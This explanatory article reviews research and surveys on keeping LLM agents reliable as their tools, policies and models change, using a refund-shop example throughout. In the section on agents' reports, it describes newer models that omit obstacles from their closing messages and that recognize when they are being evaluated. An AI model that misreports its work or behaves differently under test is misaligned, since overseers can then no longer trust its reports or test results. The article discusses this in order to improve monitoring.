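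After the changes, the agents didn't call tools incorrectly much more often, but their planning and reasoning errors rose by about a third. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, the agent searched by city name, found all the trains and got a perfect grade. The new description of the station field mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up one code for each city, searched only for trains between those two stations, and missed the rest. Its grade fell to 5, although every call had worked.

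These drops don't necessarily show that agents struggle to adapt. Each run started afresh with the current tool list, so the agents had no habits from earlier runs to unlearn. The researchers also wrote the tasks for the original tools and checked them in trial runs, so almost any change might make the tools fit the tasks less well. In a further test with real versions of 50 servers, GPT-5.4 did 12.3% worse with the historical versions than with the current ones, Sonnet 4.6 did 11.7% worse and Opus 4.6 did 4.1% worse. A poorer fit between the tasks and the older versions would explain this better than trouble keeping up with updates.

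Adding modules to the agent recovered part of the loss. On the most heavily changed servers, GPT-5.4's grade rose from 6.24 to 6.52 with a planning module, to 6.60 with a reflection module (which has the agent critique its own attempts) and to 6.71 with a memory of useful routines. The memory module regained 0.47 of the 0.99 points lost. But Liu and colleagues tested the modules only on the changed servers, and the modules might have raised the grade on the original servers too.

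### Tools that appear, merge and disappear

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, studied larger changes with a system called ProEvolve. It starts from a simulated shop with 51 tools and generates a series of three updates. The first adds a capability, such as buy-now-pay-later. The second adds shortcuts, such as one tool that retrieves a customer's past purchases, which previously took several tools. The third removes tools. The researchers generated 50 such series, which gave them 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks. They also made 20 versions of an airline with 300 tasks. The table shows the average share of a task's steps that each model completed in the shop.

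| Model | Original | New capability | Shortcuts | Removed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Every model except Gemini did worse with tools removed than in the original shop. GPT-5 completed fewer steps but made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. A refund agent that did this would cost more to run and still leave the customer waiting.

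Li and colleagues attribute the differences between columns to the updates, but they generated new tasks for each version. Some of GPT-5's gain from shortcuts, for example, may have come from easier tasks. The different task sets may also explain why new tools often helped in this study but usually hurt in MCPEvol-Bench.

### Procedures that go out of date

An agent that keeps notes between runs does carry over old methods that it has to drop. Li and colleagues gave agents either the raw record of their work in an earlier version of the shop or a summary of it. Most then made fewer tool calls but completed no more of the task, and sometimes less. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both kinds of memory, though it made more calls. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the raw record and worse with the summary, possibly because the summary made tools that had since been removed seem generally available.

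Du (2026) explains in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that stored instructions for using a tool become invalid when its interface changes. Developers can catch this by saving the tool's version with each procedure and checking it before reuse, but Du finds that they rarely do. An agent can also draw a lasting conclusion from a temporary fault. If it records that the refund tool always fails for orders paid by gift card, it may never try again, even after the payment company has fixed the problem.

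### Small interface changes and automatic repair

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), Chattopadhyay and two colleagues separately measured the effects of several small changes that leave a tool's function intact. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 300 requests based on conversations. Adding outdated examples or marketing language to the tool descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and renaming or reordering fields lowered it by 0.7 points. Adding one unnecessary tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7 points.

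The last number is partly due to the test's set-up. Each request originally came with only one tool, so the model could not pick the wrong one until another was added. Still, adding tools was also the most harmful change in MCPEvol-Bench. A shop that connects its refund agent to a large server should probably show the agent only the tools it needs.

The researchers also tested a repair step. Code compares each call with the tool's definition and, if the name or a required field is missing, sends the specific errors back to the model for another attempt. With all three changes combined, the repair step raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3%, compared with 72.7% when the model tried again without them. The repaired score exceeded the roughly 76% the model achieved with unchanged tools because the step also fixed ordinary mistakes. On a second test with heavier changes, it raised accuracy from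 58.0% to 80.5%. The extra attempts increased token use by between a third and a half.

This method works because a changed interface usually leads to a visibly invalid call. It would not help with the switch to cents, because a request for 40 is valid in either unit.

The researchers compared their artificial changes with 11 real ones at Stripe, a payments company, and Notion, which makes workplace software. In one of these, Stripe renamed a setting for the timing of settlements. Six of the 11 were similar to the artificial changes in descriptions and fields, three were comparable to adding tools, and two were larger redesigns that the experiment didn't cover.

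### New rules

Two benchmarks test what happens when the rules of a task change. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses τ-bench's faulty answer keys, treating the written policy as the old rule and the answer key as the new one.

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) simulated a technology company and an airline whose support rules changed over six stages. At each stage, a coding agent had to find the current rules among company documents and chats, then update a separate support agent. The airline had more than 10,000 documents, including drafts and superseded rules. The test requests involved changed rules, new rules and unchanged rules, with the unchanged ones used to check whether the update had broken anything. The tests also included boundary cases, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes.

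Most of the support agent's failures occurred while it was handling a request, even when it already had the right rule. A shop that updates its policy file therefore still has to check that the agent follows the new policy. Agents handled changed rules far better, and cost half as much to run, when they worked from a compiled wiki than when they searched the original documents.

Every model struggled when the documents didn't cover a situation. In one test, the researchers deleted decisive clauses from two rules, so the right response was to leave the affected fields unchanged or ask a human. The refund agent would be in the same position when the first customer tried to return made-to-order furniture.

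### Repairs that pass the test but are wrong

When a tool changes, developers increasingly ask a model to repair the code that depends on it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how many bad repairs pass a pre-release test in *Accepted but Wrong*. They built 73 tasks, most of them based on 60 documented changes in the programming systems Python and Node.js and the database SQLite. Some changes cause an error, while others alter the result without one. For instance, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals may no longer match those already stored in a ledger.

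In the main experiment, the researchers listed possible code fragments for each repair and ran every combination. They then compared two release tests, one that used only typical inputs and one that added a single input, chosen from the release note, to test the change. The table shows the share of wrong repairs that passed.

| Release test | All changes | Silent changes | Changes that cause errors |
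|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 41.0% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| Typical inputs plus one for the change | 6.5% | 8.0% | 5.3% |

The added input didn't cause the test to reject more correct repairs. The refund policy shows why adding an input helps. The cracked kettle arrived 12 days before the complaint, so a test based on it would pass under both a 30-day and a 14-day return period. A test with a kettle that arrived 20 days before the complaint would show whether the agent still follows the old rule.

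The percentages depend on which wrong repairs the researchers put on the list. With a longer list, 27.8% of wrong repairs passed on typical inputs, and the added input reduced this to 4.5%. When models wrote whole programs, the added input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For the stronger GPT-5.6-luna, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. Better models' mistakes may be harder to catch, but the estimate is rough because GPT-5.6-luna wrote only 23 wrong programs that ran without an error on typical inputs. The study didn't include web services, such as a payment company's, or any flagship model.

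### Why other tests find almost no effect

When Rabanser and colleagues altered interfaces, agents kept about 95% of their accuracy, which seems to conflict with the drops of 14% found elsewhere. To make the studies easier to compare, the table uses that group's robustness ratio (the score after the change divided by the score before it, capped at 1) for all of them, averaged across models where a study tested several.

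| Change | Study | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed or reordered fields | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 1 | 0.99 |
| Altered descriptions | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 1 | 0.98 |
| New formats and field names | Rabanser and colleagues | 15 | 0.95 |
| One similar tool added | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 1 | 0.94 |
| Five rounds of mixed changes | Liu and colleagues | 12 | 0.91 |
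| Tools removed after two other updates | Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.81 |

Most of the conflict between the 5% loss and the often-quoted drops of 13.7% and 14.4% disappears because those drops are among the larger ones in MCPEvol-Bench, whose average is much closer to 5%. The remaining differences broadly follow the size of the change. An agent can keep the same plan when 14:00:00 is written as 2:00 PM, but it may need a different one when a tool is new or missing.

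The tasks and scoring also differ. The airline test uses one company's tools and counts only success or failure. Tasks in MCPEvol-Bench combine tools from several servers, and its grader can take off points for an incomplete answer. Because the ratio can't exceed 1, chance gains don't offset chance losses, which makes agents look slightly more fragile than they are.

None of these ratios measures how an agent performs when the meaning of an amount changes or a refund policy is out of date. An agent could score 0.99 on renamed fields and still pay every customer the wrong amount because it confuses dollars with cents.

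All the experiments in the table also predate the models of autumn 2026. The newest models in MCPEvol-Bench came out in early 2026, and ProEvolve's are from 2025. Nobody seems to have published a retest with GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, and the older results only weakly indicate what one would find. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the percentage lost to changed tools stayed about the same, but grades rose enough that GPT-5.4 did about as well with the changed tools as GPT-5.1 did with the original ones.

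## How people keep an agent working

When an agent's results get worse, someone has to notice, find the cause and repair it without breaking anything else. The work follows a cycle:

1. Record the trajectory of every run.
2. Find the runs that failed.
3. Trace each failure to its cause.
4. Change an instruction, a tool or a permission.
5. Rerun the regression tests, which are stored cases that show whether something that used to work still does.
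6. Release the new version to a small share of users.
7. Monitor the results, and go back to step 2 when something goes wrong.

### One failure from start to finish

The example below adapts a case from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), using invented numbers. In the original case, a support ticket contained a typo, and an agent changed the address on account 132 instead of account 123. The customer database reported success because the update itself had worked.

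Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month. A customer reports a cracked kettle but swaps two digits of the order number, which gives the number of someone else's order for the same kettle. The agent refunds $40 to the other customer's card and emails the first customer to say the money is on its way. Every tool call succeeds, and the refund doesn't exceed the price paid.

The shop's software has saved the customer's message, the versions of the model and instructions, and every tool call with its result. AAIF also recommends recording which rule allowed each action, while keeping passwords and other secrets out of the log. Anthropic lacked such records when it launched Claude Research, a product in which several agents search in parallel. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users complained that the agents missed information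 that was easy to find. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, bad sources or broken tools until it added detailed tracing.

Two weeks later, the customer asks where the money is, and an employee finds the mistake in the log. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, so an engineer searches the past month's refunds for cases where the sender's email address differs from the buyer's. There are 48. Employees read them all and find that 41 were correct. In 29 of these, the sender had received the item as a gift, and in the other 12, the buyer had written from a second address. The remaining seven refunds went to strangers. Only one of those seven buyers had complained, and none of the strangers had reported the $40.

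According to the log, the order tool returned the buyer's name and email address, so the model had the information to detect the mismatch. When the engineer reruns the case ten times, the agent pays the stranger six times and asks the customer to check the number four times, so a single successful rerun would have proved very little. The engineer can't repair the model but can change the instructions, which never mention comparing addresses, and the refund tool, which accepts any order number in the shop.

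The quickest fix is a new instruction to refund an order only if the email address on the order matches the sender's. With this instruction, the agent handles all seven cases correctly in each of ten runs.

Then the engineer runs the regression tests. The shop has 60 stored cases, each with a copy of the order database and the correct final state. In one of them, a customer received a broken toaster as a gift, and the agent should refund the relative who bought it. The old version passed this test every time, but the new one refuses the refund in all five runs, as instructed. If the shop had released the new version, it would have denied legitimate refunds to about 41 customers a month in order to prevent seven errors.

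The engineer removes the instruction and changes the permission instead. The refund tool now compares the sender's address with those of the buyer and any gift recipient on the order, and if neither matches, it holds the payment for an employee to review. All 60 stored cases pass, and so do the new ones with swapped digits. Employees will review about 19 refunds a month, including the seven errors and the 12 requests from second addresses. At five minutes each, that takes about an hour and a half.

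AAIF prefers this kind of repair because better prompts and stronger models can make mistakes rarer but can't guarantee how an agent will act. It recommends having the model propose each action and separate code decide whether to allow it. It also suggests giving each payment a unique identifier, so that a retry after a timeout can't pay the customer twice. Engineers at Salesforce report that one of their agents became far more reliable once they moved arithmetic and scheduling out of the model and into ordinary software. But a check can still fail when it relies on false information. For example, the shop's new check will let the refund through if someone forges the sender's address.

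The shop first sends 5% of requests to the new version, which handles about 230 requests in two weeks. That is enough to reveal a large fault, such as dozens of held payments, but not to confirm that the repair worked. Even at the old error rate of seven in 10,000, there would be only about a 15% chance of seeing any misdirected refunds among 230 requests. Anthropic similarly shifted users gradually to new versions of Claude Research, keeping the old version running alongside the new one because an update could catch agents in the middle of a job.

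After the full release, the shop tracks the number of held payments, reversed refunds and repeat complaints. A month later, the number of held payments jumps. The shop's redesigned website no longer saves gift recipients' names, so the tool holds every gift refund, and the engineer starts the cycle again.

### How many test cases are enough

The toaster case revealed the first fix's flaw because the agent failed it every time. A small general decline is much harder to detect. If p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the new one, the number of independent cases needed for each version is roughly

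n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the decline if it is real, at 80%. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 cases per version.

| Change in success rate | Cases needed per version |
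|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,200 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,300 |

With its 60 cases, the shop would have only about an 18% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, which would double the number of failed refunds. Failures also double in the last row of the table, but detecting that change takes five times as many cases. So the more reliable the agent becomes, the more cases it takes to check that it has stayed that way.

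Rerunning the same few cases gives less information than testing new ones, because an agent tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same case. Suppose the shop runs 50 cases nine times each, and results on the same case have a correlation of 0.5. The 450 runs then estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 90 independent cases would, since 450 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 90.

The shop needs fewer cases if it gives both versions the same ones, since only the cases on which their results differ then help show which version is better. If 7% of cases pass with the old version and fail with the new one, and 2% do the opposite, about 280 cases are enough. A shop that only needs to know whether the new version is worse could also use a one-sided test, which reduces the original 430 to about 340.

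Preparing such a test usually costs more than the computing time to run it. Someone has to write each case, set up its data and decide on the right outcome. At 15 minutes per case, 430 cases would take an employee almost three working weeks. When the refund policy changes, some of the expected outcomes change, so someone also has to update the test set.

### What agents leave out of their reports

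Reading trajectories is slow, but relying on the agent's closing message is risky because it may leave out problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two of the tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A team that builds its own harness would have to write and test similar instructions.

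Omissions like this could mislead the shop. Suppose the policy lookup fails and the agent guesses that damaged goods qualify for a full refund. Its message, "Refund of $40 issued for a damaged kettle", would be true but wouldn't tell employees that the agent had guessed the policy. Vudathala (2026), in *Agentic AI Reliability*, argues that a good final answer doesn't prove the work was correct, and recommends checking the authoritative records. The shop should count refunds in the payment system and look for failed calls in the software's own log.

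A model may also behave differently in tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model takes more care when it recognizes a test, a perfect regression score would overstate its performance with real customers. Test cases built from real requests should be harder to recognize, but people still need to monitor the agent after release.

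### How teams worked in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of how companies do this work. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then analyzed the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so most of the paper's percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

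| Practice | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| Another model judges the output | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| People write the prompts, alone or with a model's help | 79% | 53 survey responses |
| No benchmark set (test tasks with expected outputs) | 75% | 20 case studies |

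Teams mostly kept runs short on purpose. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the main sequence of steps in advance, so many of these systems were closer to workflows than to agents. Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent could read data and write bug reports but couldn't change the systems it examined, and others worked in a sandbox until their output passed fixed checks. Companies often started with their own employees as users, because errors there did less harm and an expert was nearby.

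Often the agent recommended an action and an expert approved it. Some teams had a second model rate its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would discover the cases in which the second model was confident and wrong. Most teams could wait for a person, since 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

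The 15 teams without a benchmark set relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. They had practical reasons. In regulated fields, public data was scarce, and two teams spent months collecting and labeling their own. Another team's tools and dialogue differed for every client, so a test set for one client wouldn't suit the next. Feedback could also be slow, since mistakes by an agent that prepared insurance approvals might be discovered only when a claim lost money or a patient's approval was late.

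These percentages describe a particular group of teams, not the whole industry. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional networks, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They advertised the survey on social media and at events about agents. They also studied working deployments, so teams that gave up are missing. Even if the sample were random, with 31 answers the true figure behind the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 89%. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

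### Why teams avoid fine-tuning

A shop could fine-tune a model on its past refunds instead of writing longer instructions, but 14 of the 20 teams did not fine-tune. Two said existing models already met their needs. Others said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they would have to pay for it again with each new base model. Instructions may also need changes after a model upgrade, but an engineer can edit them in minutes and see exactly what changed.

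The six teams that did use further training often had a specific reason, such as specialized business knowledge. Speed may be another reason, since three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had trained their models, but four teams are too few to establish a pattern.

One team kept old models running alongside new ones because a newer model could break a working process. Its prompts, harness and tests had all come to depend on how a particular model behaved. Keeping both gives the team time to repair each process separately, but it then has two sets of behavior to test and monitor. The team can do this only until the provider shuts the old model down.

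### Human approval in 2026

More recent evidence comes mainly from surveys of managers. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks companies whether they let agents make changes to live systems based on automated tests alone. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents either allowed this for some changes or were working to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

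*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the August survey had 140 respondents. Since 16% of them worked at organizations without autonomous agents, the 56% is based on about 118 people. If July's sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 19 points. But the two surveys reached different groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, all self-selected. August's group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, 53% compared with 44%. Among those people, the share fell further, from 88% to 61%, so their greater presence in August doesn't explain the drop.

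An earlier survey makes July look like a high point. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports 66% for June, from 157 respondents. If that is a percentage of all respondents, including those whose organizations have no agents, the comparable figure for August is 47%. Companies may well have become more cautious over the summer, but three small surveys can't show by how much or why.

The respondents had reason for caution. In August, 61% of those whose organizations test agents before release said that at least one agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then failed customers within the past year. In an earlier wave, reported by Machine Learning Times, the figure was half, and only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. The most common complaint was that test results didn't match what happened in practice. Monitoring has gaps too. *AI agent observability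 is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an October survey in which 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, but 56% can't measure the quality of the output.

In August, 27% of all respondents already let some low-risk agents make changes without review, so these surveys don't show a general retreat from automation. Managers also distinguished between tasks a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% of the 603 business and technology leaders in a July 2025 survey, sponsored by two companies that sell automation services, trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. The refund shop makes the same distinction when it pays matching refunds automatically and holds the rest.

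Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may remain a deliberate design choice even as models improve. This is plausible where mistakes have serious consequences or where only an expert can recognize them. However, their interviews cover models from 2025. Approval is also only useful if reviewers catch mistakes, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. Anyone who relies on human approval should test it by occasionally adding a known error to the queue and recording whether the reviewer stops it.

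### Who does the work

*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how several companies divide the work of keeping agents working. Most of the information comes from the companies or their suppliers, so it is better evidence of how they organize this work than of how well their agents perform.

Lyft, the ride-hailing company, splits this work among three groups. The specialists who review customer-support tickets write prompts for agents that handle fairly simple problems. Engineers provide the tools, review each prompt before release and run automated checks for mistakes such as a reference to a tool that doesn't exist. Data scientists run the evaluations. For more complex agents, the technical teams do all the work. Cases involving fraud or safety go to people, but Lyft doesn't prescribe every step for its agents, because a rigid script doesn't cover situations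 that nobody foresaw.

At Duke Energy, an electricity company, agents coordinate the simulations used in grid planning, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialized agents work in sequence to help prepare a credit memo, and employees remain responsible for the final analysis. If each of 70 agents were right 99% of the time and no one corrected any errors, about half of the memos would contain a mistake. Employees would then have many mistakes to catch in the final review unless the bank also checked the intermediate results.

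Some of the work starts before the agent exists. Tottenham Hotspur, a football club, spent about two years consolidating customer records before it launched a support agent for fans. Other companies use a shared platform to control access, monitoring and testing for many agents. Wood Mackenzie, a research and consulting firm, built one after it found that 88% of its AI prototypes had never reached widespread use.

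### What upkeep costs

Nobody seems to have published a sound figure for the staff time that agents need. The Executive Brief's *Enterprises aren't failing models* carries the headline that 77% of companies "burn engineering time" on the software around their models, based on a VentureBeat survey of 132 technology leaders in May 2026. That percentage doesn't show how many hours the companies spent, or how much of that time went to upkeep rather than construction. Lorica reports that the agent platform at MRH Trowe, a financial services firm, cost about $14 per user in the first month that some 400 employees had access to it. That figure doesn't show how many hours people spend testing and repairing the agents.

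Whether an agent saves time overall depends on how much upkeep it needs and how many requests it handles. Suppose an employee needs five minutes to process a refund and the agent needs 80 hours of upkeep a month. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month saves about 830 hours of processing, roughly ten times the upkeep. A shop with 500 requests saves only about 42 hours and would do better to process the refunds by hand. Much of the upkeep, such as rewriting test cases after a policy change, takes about as long for a small shop as for a large one. A small shop therefore has a good reason to buy an agent from a vendor that spreads this work over many customers, though the shop would still have to check its own policies and permissions.

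### Compared with software maintenance and supervision

Most of the upkeep cycle comes from ordinary software engineering, so the need for maintenance doesn't by itself set agents apart. Programmers of other software also keep logs, run regression tests, release to a few users first and repair their products when another company changes a service.

Agents are harder to diagnose and test than conventional programs. A conventional program usually gives the same result for the same input, so a programmer can reproduce a fault, find the faulty line and confirm the repair with one test. The refund agent made its mistake in only six of ten reruns, and no line of code contained the error. A programmer can also often work out which parts of a program a change could affect, but one sentence in a prompt can influence any decision the agent makes. For example, an instruction about mistyped order numbers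 unintentionally blocked refunds for gifts. Engineers can reduce these difficulties by moving fixed rules into code, as the shop did.

There is little research on how agents perform over years of use. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on the engineering of agents and found many controlled evaluations, but much less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation. Conventional software has a far longer record, so it's hard to say whether agents need more maintenance in total than it does or just a different kind.

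Supervising an agent also resembles supervising staff. A manager limits how much a new clerk can refund, checks some of the clerk's work and takes over unusual cases. Agents are easier to supervise in some ways, because the shop has a complete record of every call, can rerun the same case ten times and can change the rules for all future requests at once. But a bad change also affects all of those requests, while one clerk's misunderstanding affects only that clerk's customers. Changing an agent's instructions can also have side effects that a manager wouldn't normally expect from an experienced clerk. An agent told to watch for mistyped order numbers might start refusing refunds for gifts, and the shop might need hundreds of test cases to find out.

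## How an agent's learning differs from an employee's

When a supervisor corrects a clerk, the clerk usually remembers the correction the next day. A refund agent can follow a correction for the rest of the run, but the model retains nothing afterward. The correction lasts only if a person or software stores it and adds it to later prompts.

### Learning within a run and between runs

During a run, an agent adapts to what it reads. If a search by order number finds nothing, that result is added to the context, and the model can try the customer's email address instead. Researchers call this in-context learning. A model can learn things this way that are hard to put into rules. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), an AI podcast host, sometimes writes essays with a language model, one passage at a time. The model's first suggestions are bad, but it starts to make good ones after Patel rewrites the paragraph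 and shows it the new version. The model loses this grasp of Patel's style by the end of the session.

The researchers behind *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience, describe learning between runs with one rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θₙ stands for the model's weights before update number n, and sₙ for the persistent state, such as notes and stored procedures. The experience eₙ includes tool calls, their results and any feedback. Uₙ is whatever procedure turns these into new weights and a new state. Deployed agents normally leave the weights alone, so the rule becomes

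Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

Anything an agent learns in one run and keeps for the next has to be in its stored state, s. That state can get worse as well as better, for example when the agent saves a garbled note. Stored files may let an agent continue an old job without making it any better at the work.

The rule doesn't cover the harness's code, which the researchers keep fixed in their test. In practice engineers change that code too, as one did after the refund agent paid strangers. The agent made fewer mistakes afterward, although the engineer, rather than the agent, had learned something.

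*Continual Learning Exam* also ranks systems by how much of the learning process they control. On the lowest of its five tiers, fixed rules determine what an agent keeps and when. On the second, the agent makes those choices itself within a familiar kind of task, and on the third it can do so in unfamiliar fields without people designing a new procedure. The top two tiers concern research. The paper places current products such as Codex on the first tier, with early signs of the second. A competent clerk would probably qualify for the third, because nobody has to design a new way of taking notes each time the clerk's duties change.

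### One correction, given to a clerk and to an agent

Suppose a customer returns an unused $50 gift card and gets $50 by bank transfer. A supervisor sees this and says, "Never refund gift cards in cash." By "cash" the supervisor means any money, as opposed to store credit. The rule is meant to prevent fraud by thieves who buy gift cards with stolen card numbers and then try to turn them into money.

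A new clerk might ask why the rule exists, and the answer would settle many related cases. If a customer returns a kettle bought with a gift card, the clerk can see that a bank transfer would open the same loophole, and put the refund on a new gift card. Another customer might want the last $3 on a card in a state where the law requires shops to pay out small balances. The clerk may not know that law but could suspect that the supervisor didn't mean the rule to cover $3, and ask. The clerk could also misunderstand the rule, or forget it before the next gift card comes in.

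The agent will probably obey the supervisor's correction if it arrives during the run. But the correction can be lost at five points before it affects next week's customers.

| How the lesson is lost | What happened | What the agent does next week |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes it down | The supervisor reversed the transfer in the payment system, so the agent's records don't mention it | Pays for the next gift card by bank transfer |
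| The summary is wrong | The stored note reads "No cash refunds" | Refuses to send money to people who paid for a kettle by bank card |
| The search misses the note | The note mentions gift cards, but the customer writes "voucher" | Pays by bank transfer |
| The agent applies it too broadly | An order contains a gift card and a kettle, both bought with a bank card | Offers only store credit for the kettle |
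| An older note contradicts it | Last year's note reads "Unused gift cards: bank transfer on request" | Pays in some runs and refuses in others |

The first kind of loss seems common. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, teams usually patch a prompt or close a ticket, and the same type of mistake eventually comes back. As an example of the second kind, Patel says Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary left out the reason for it. Keeping the reason would also help stop a model from applying a lesson too broadly. If the gift card note mentions stolen card numbers, the model is more likely to recognize that a broken kettle is a different matter.

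The shop could prevent the third kind of loss by including the note in every prompt. That works for one rule but becomes expensive with many. If the notes grew to 50,000 tokens and each of 10,000 monthly refunds took five model calls, the model would process 2.5 billion tokens of notes a month. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the notes would still take up space in the context. Contradictions are easier to deal with if every note has a date and someone deletes old notes when new ones replace them.

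Even a small chance of losing the correction at each point adds up. If the correction has a 95% chance of getting past each point, independently of the others, the shop has a 90% chance of ending up with an accurate note (0.95²), and each later run that needs the note has an 86% chance of using it properly (0.95³). The failures in later runs are more troublesome in practice, because an agent that follows a rule in six runs out of seven can easily pass a quick test.

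The shop shouldn't rely on notes for a rule this simple, because an engineer can make the refund tool reject bank transfers for gift cards. But a correction such as "be more patient with people returning gifts for someone who has died" is hard to express in code, so the agent has to get it from its instructions or notes.

### Why providers rarely update the weights for one customer

The shop could try to train the correction into the model's weights, so the agent wouldn't need to find a note. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a neural network learned before. Researchers described it in 1989.

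A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let it score each refund as

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where 1 means "pay money" and 0 means "don't". The input x₁ is 1 for every refund, and x₂ is 1 only for gift cards. At first w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the model pays money for everything. Now train it on the correction alone, that gift cards should score 0. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to its input. Both inputs are 1 for a gift card, so both weights fall equally until w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. Gift cards now score 0, but ordinary refunds score only 0.5, although nobody wanted to change them. If the training had included ordinary refunds as well, it would have ended at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, which gets both right.

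Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, is still one of the main remedies for forgetting. Other methods limit how much the weights that matter most for earlier tasks can change, or freeze the existing weights and train a small set of extra ones. A company that rents a commercial model can't do much replay itself because it doesn't have the model's original training data.

Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in large models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says forgetting is no less inevitable than it was in the first tiny networks, and mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, cites findings that larger models forgot less, especially after broad initial training, and that knowledge that seemed lost was often still present in a network's inner layers. Lampinen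 adds that companies already train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the previous one. This is a good argument that forgetting is manageable for a company that controls the data and has months to test the result, but a weaker one for a shop that wants to add yesterday's corrections overnight. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but he has also co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

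Continual training can already be worthwhile in narrow settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of Bosch data, using models that predict maintenance needs and had to handle 25 product configurations as they came into use. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The models had one narrow task and more sensor data than the factory could store.

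The shop has far fewer examples to learn from. The mistyped order numbers, for instance, came up only seven times in a month. Supervisors may also disagree about what the agent should have done, and customers who complain aren't always right. If a model changed its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could train it to misbehave.

Cost is another obstacle. Providers keep prices down by running many customers' requests through the same copy of the weights at once. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that one large model, DeepSeek V3, needs to generate more than 2,400 outputs at once to run efficiently, and that a single user with a private copy might use computing power 100 times less efficiently. The shop would fall far short of that number, since if each refund takes a minute, it has an average of only about 0.2 refunds in progress at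 any moment.

Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that a provider attaches to a shared, frozen model, avoid most of this cost. Each needs about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Google already lets businesses adapt Gemini this way. Adapters work well for modest changes, such as a shop's tone or its usual decisions, but less well for large new skills.

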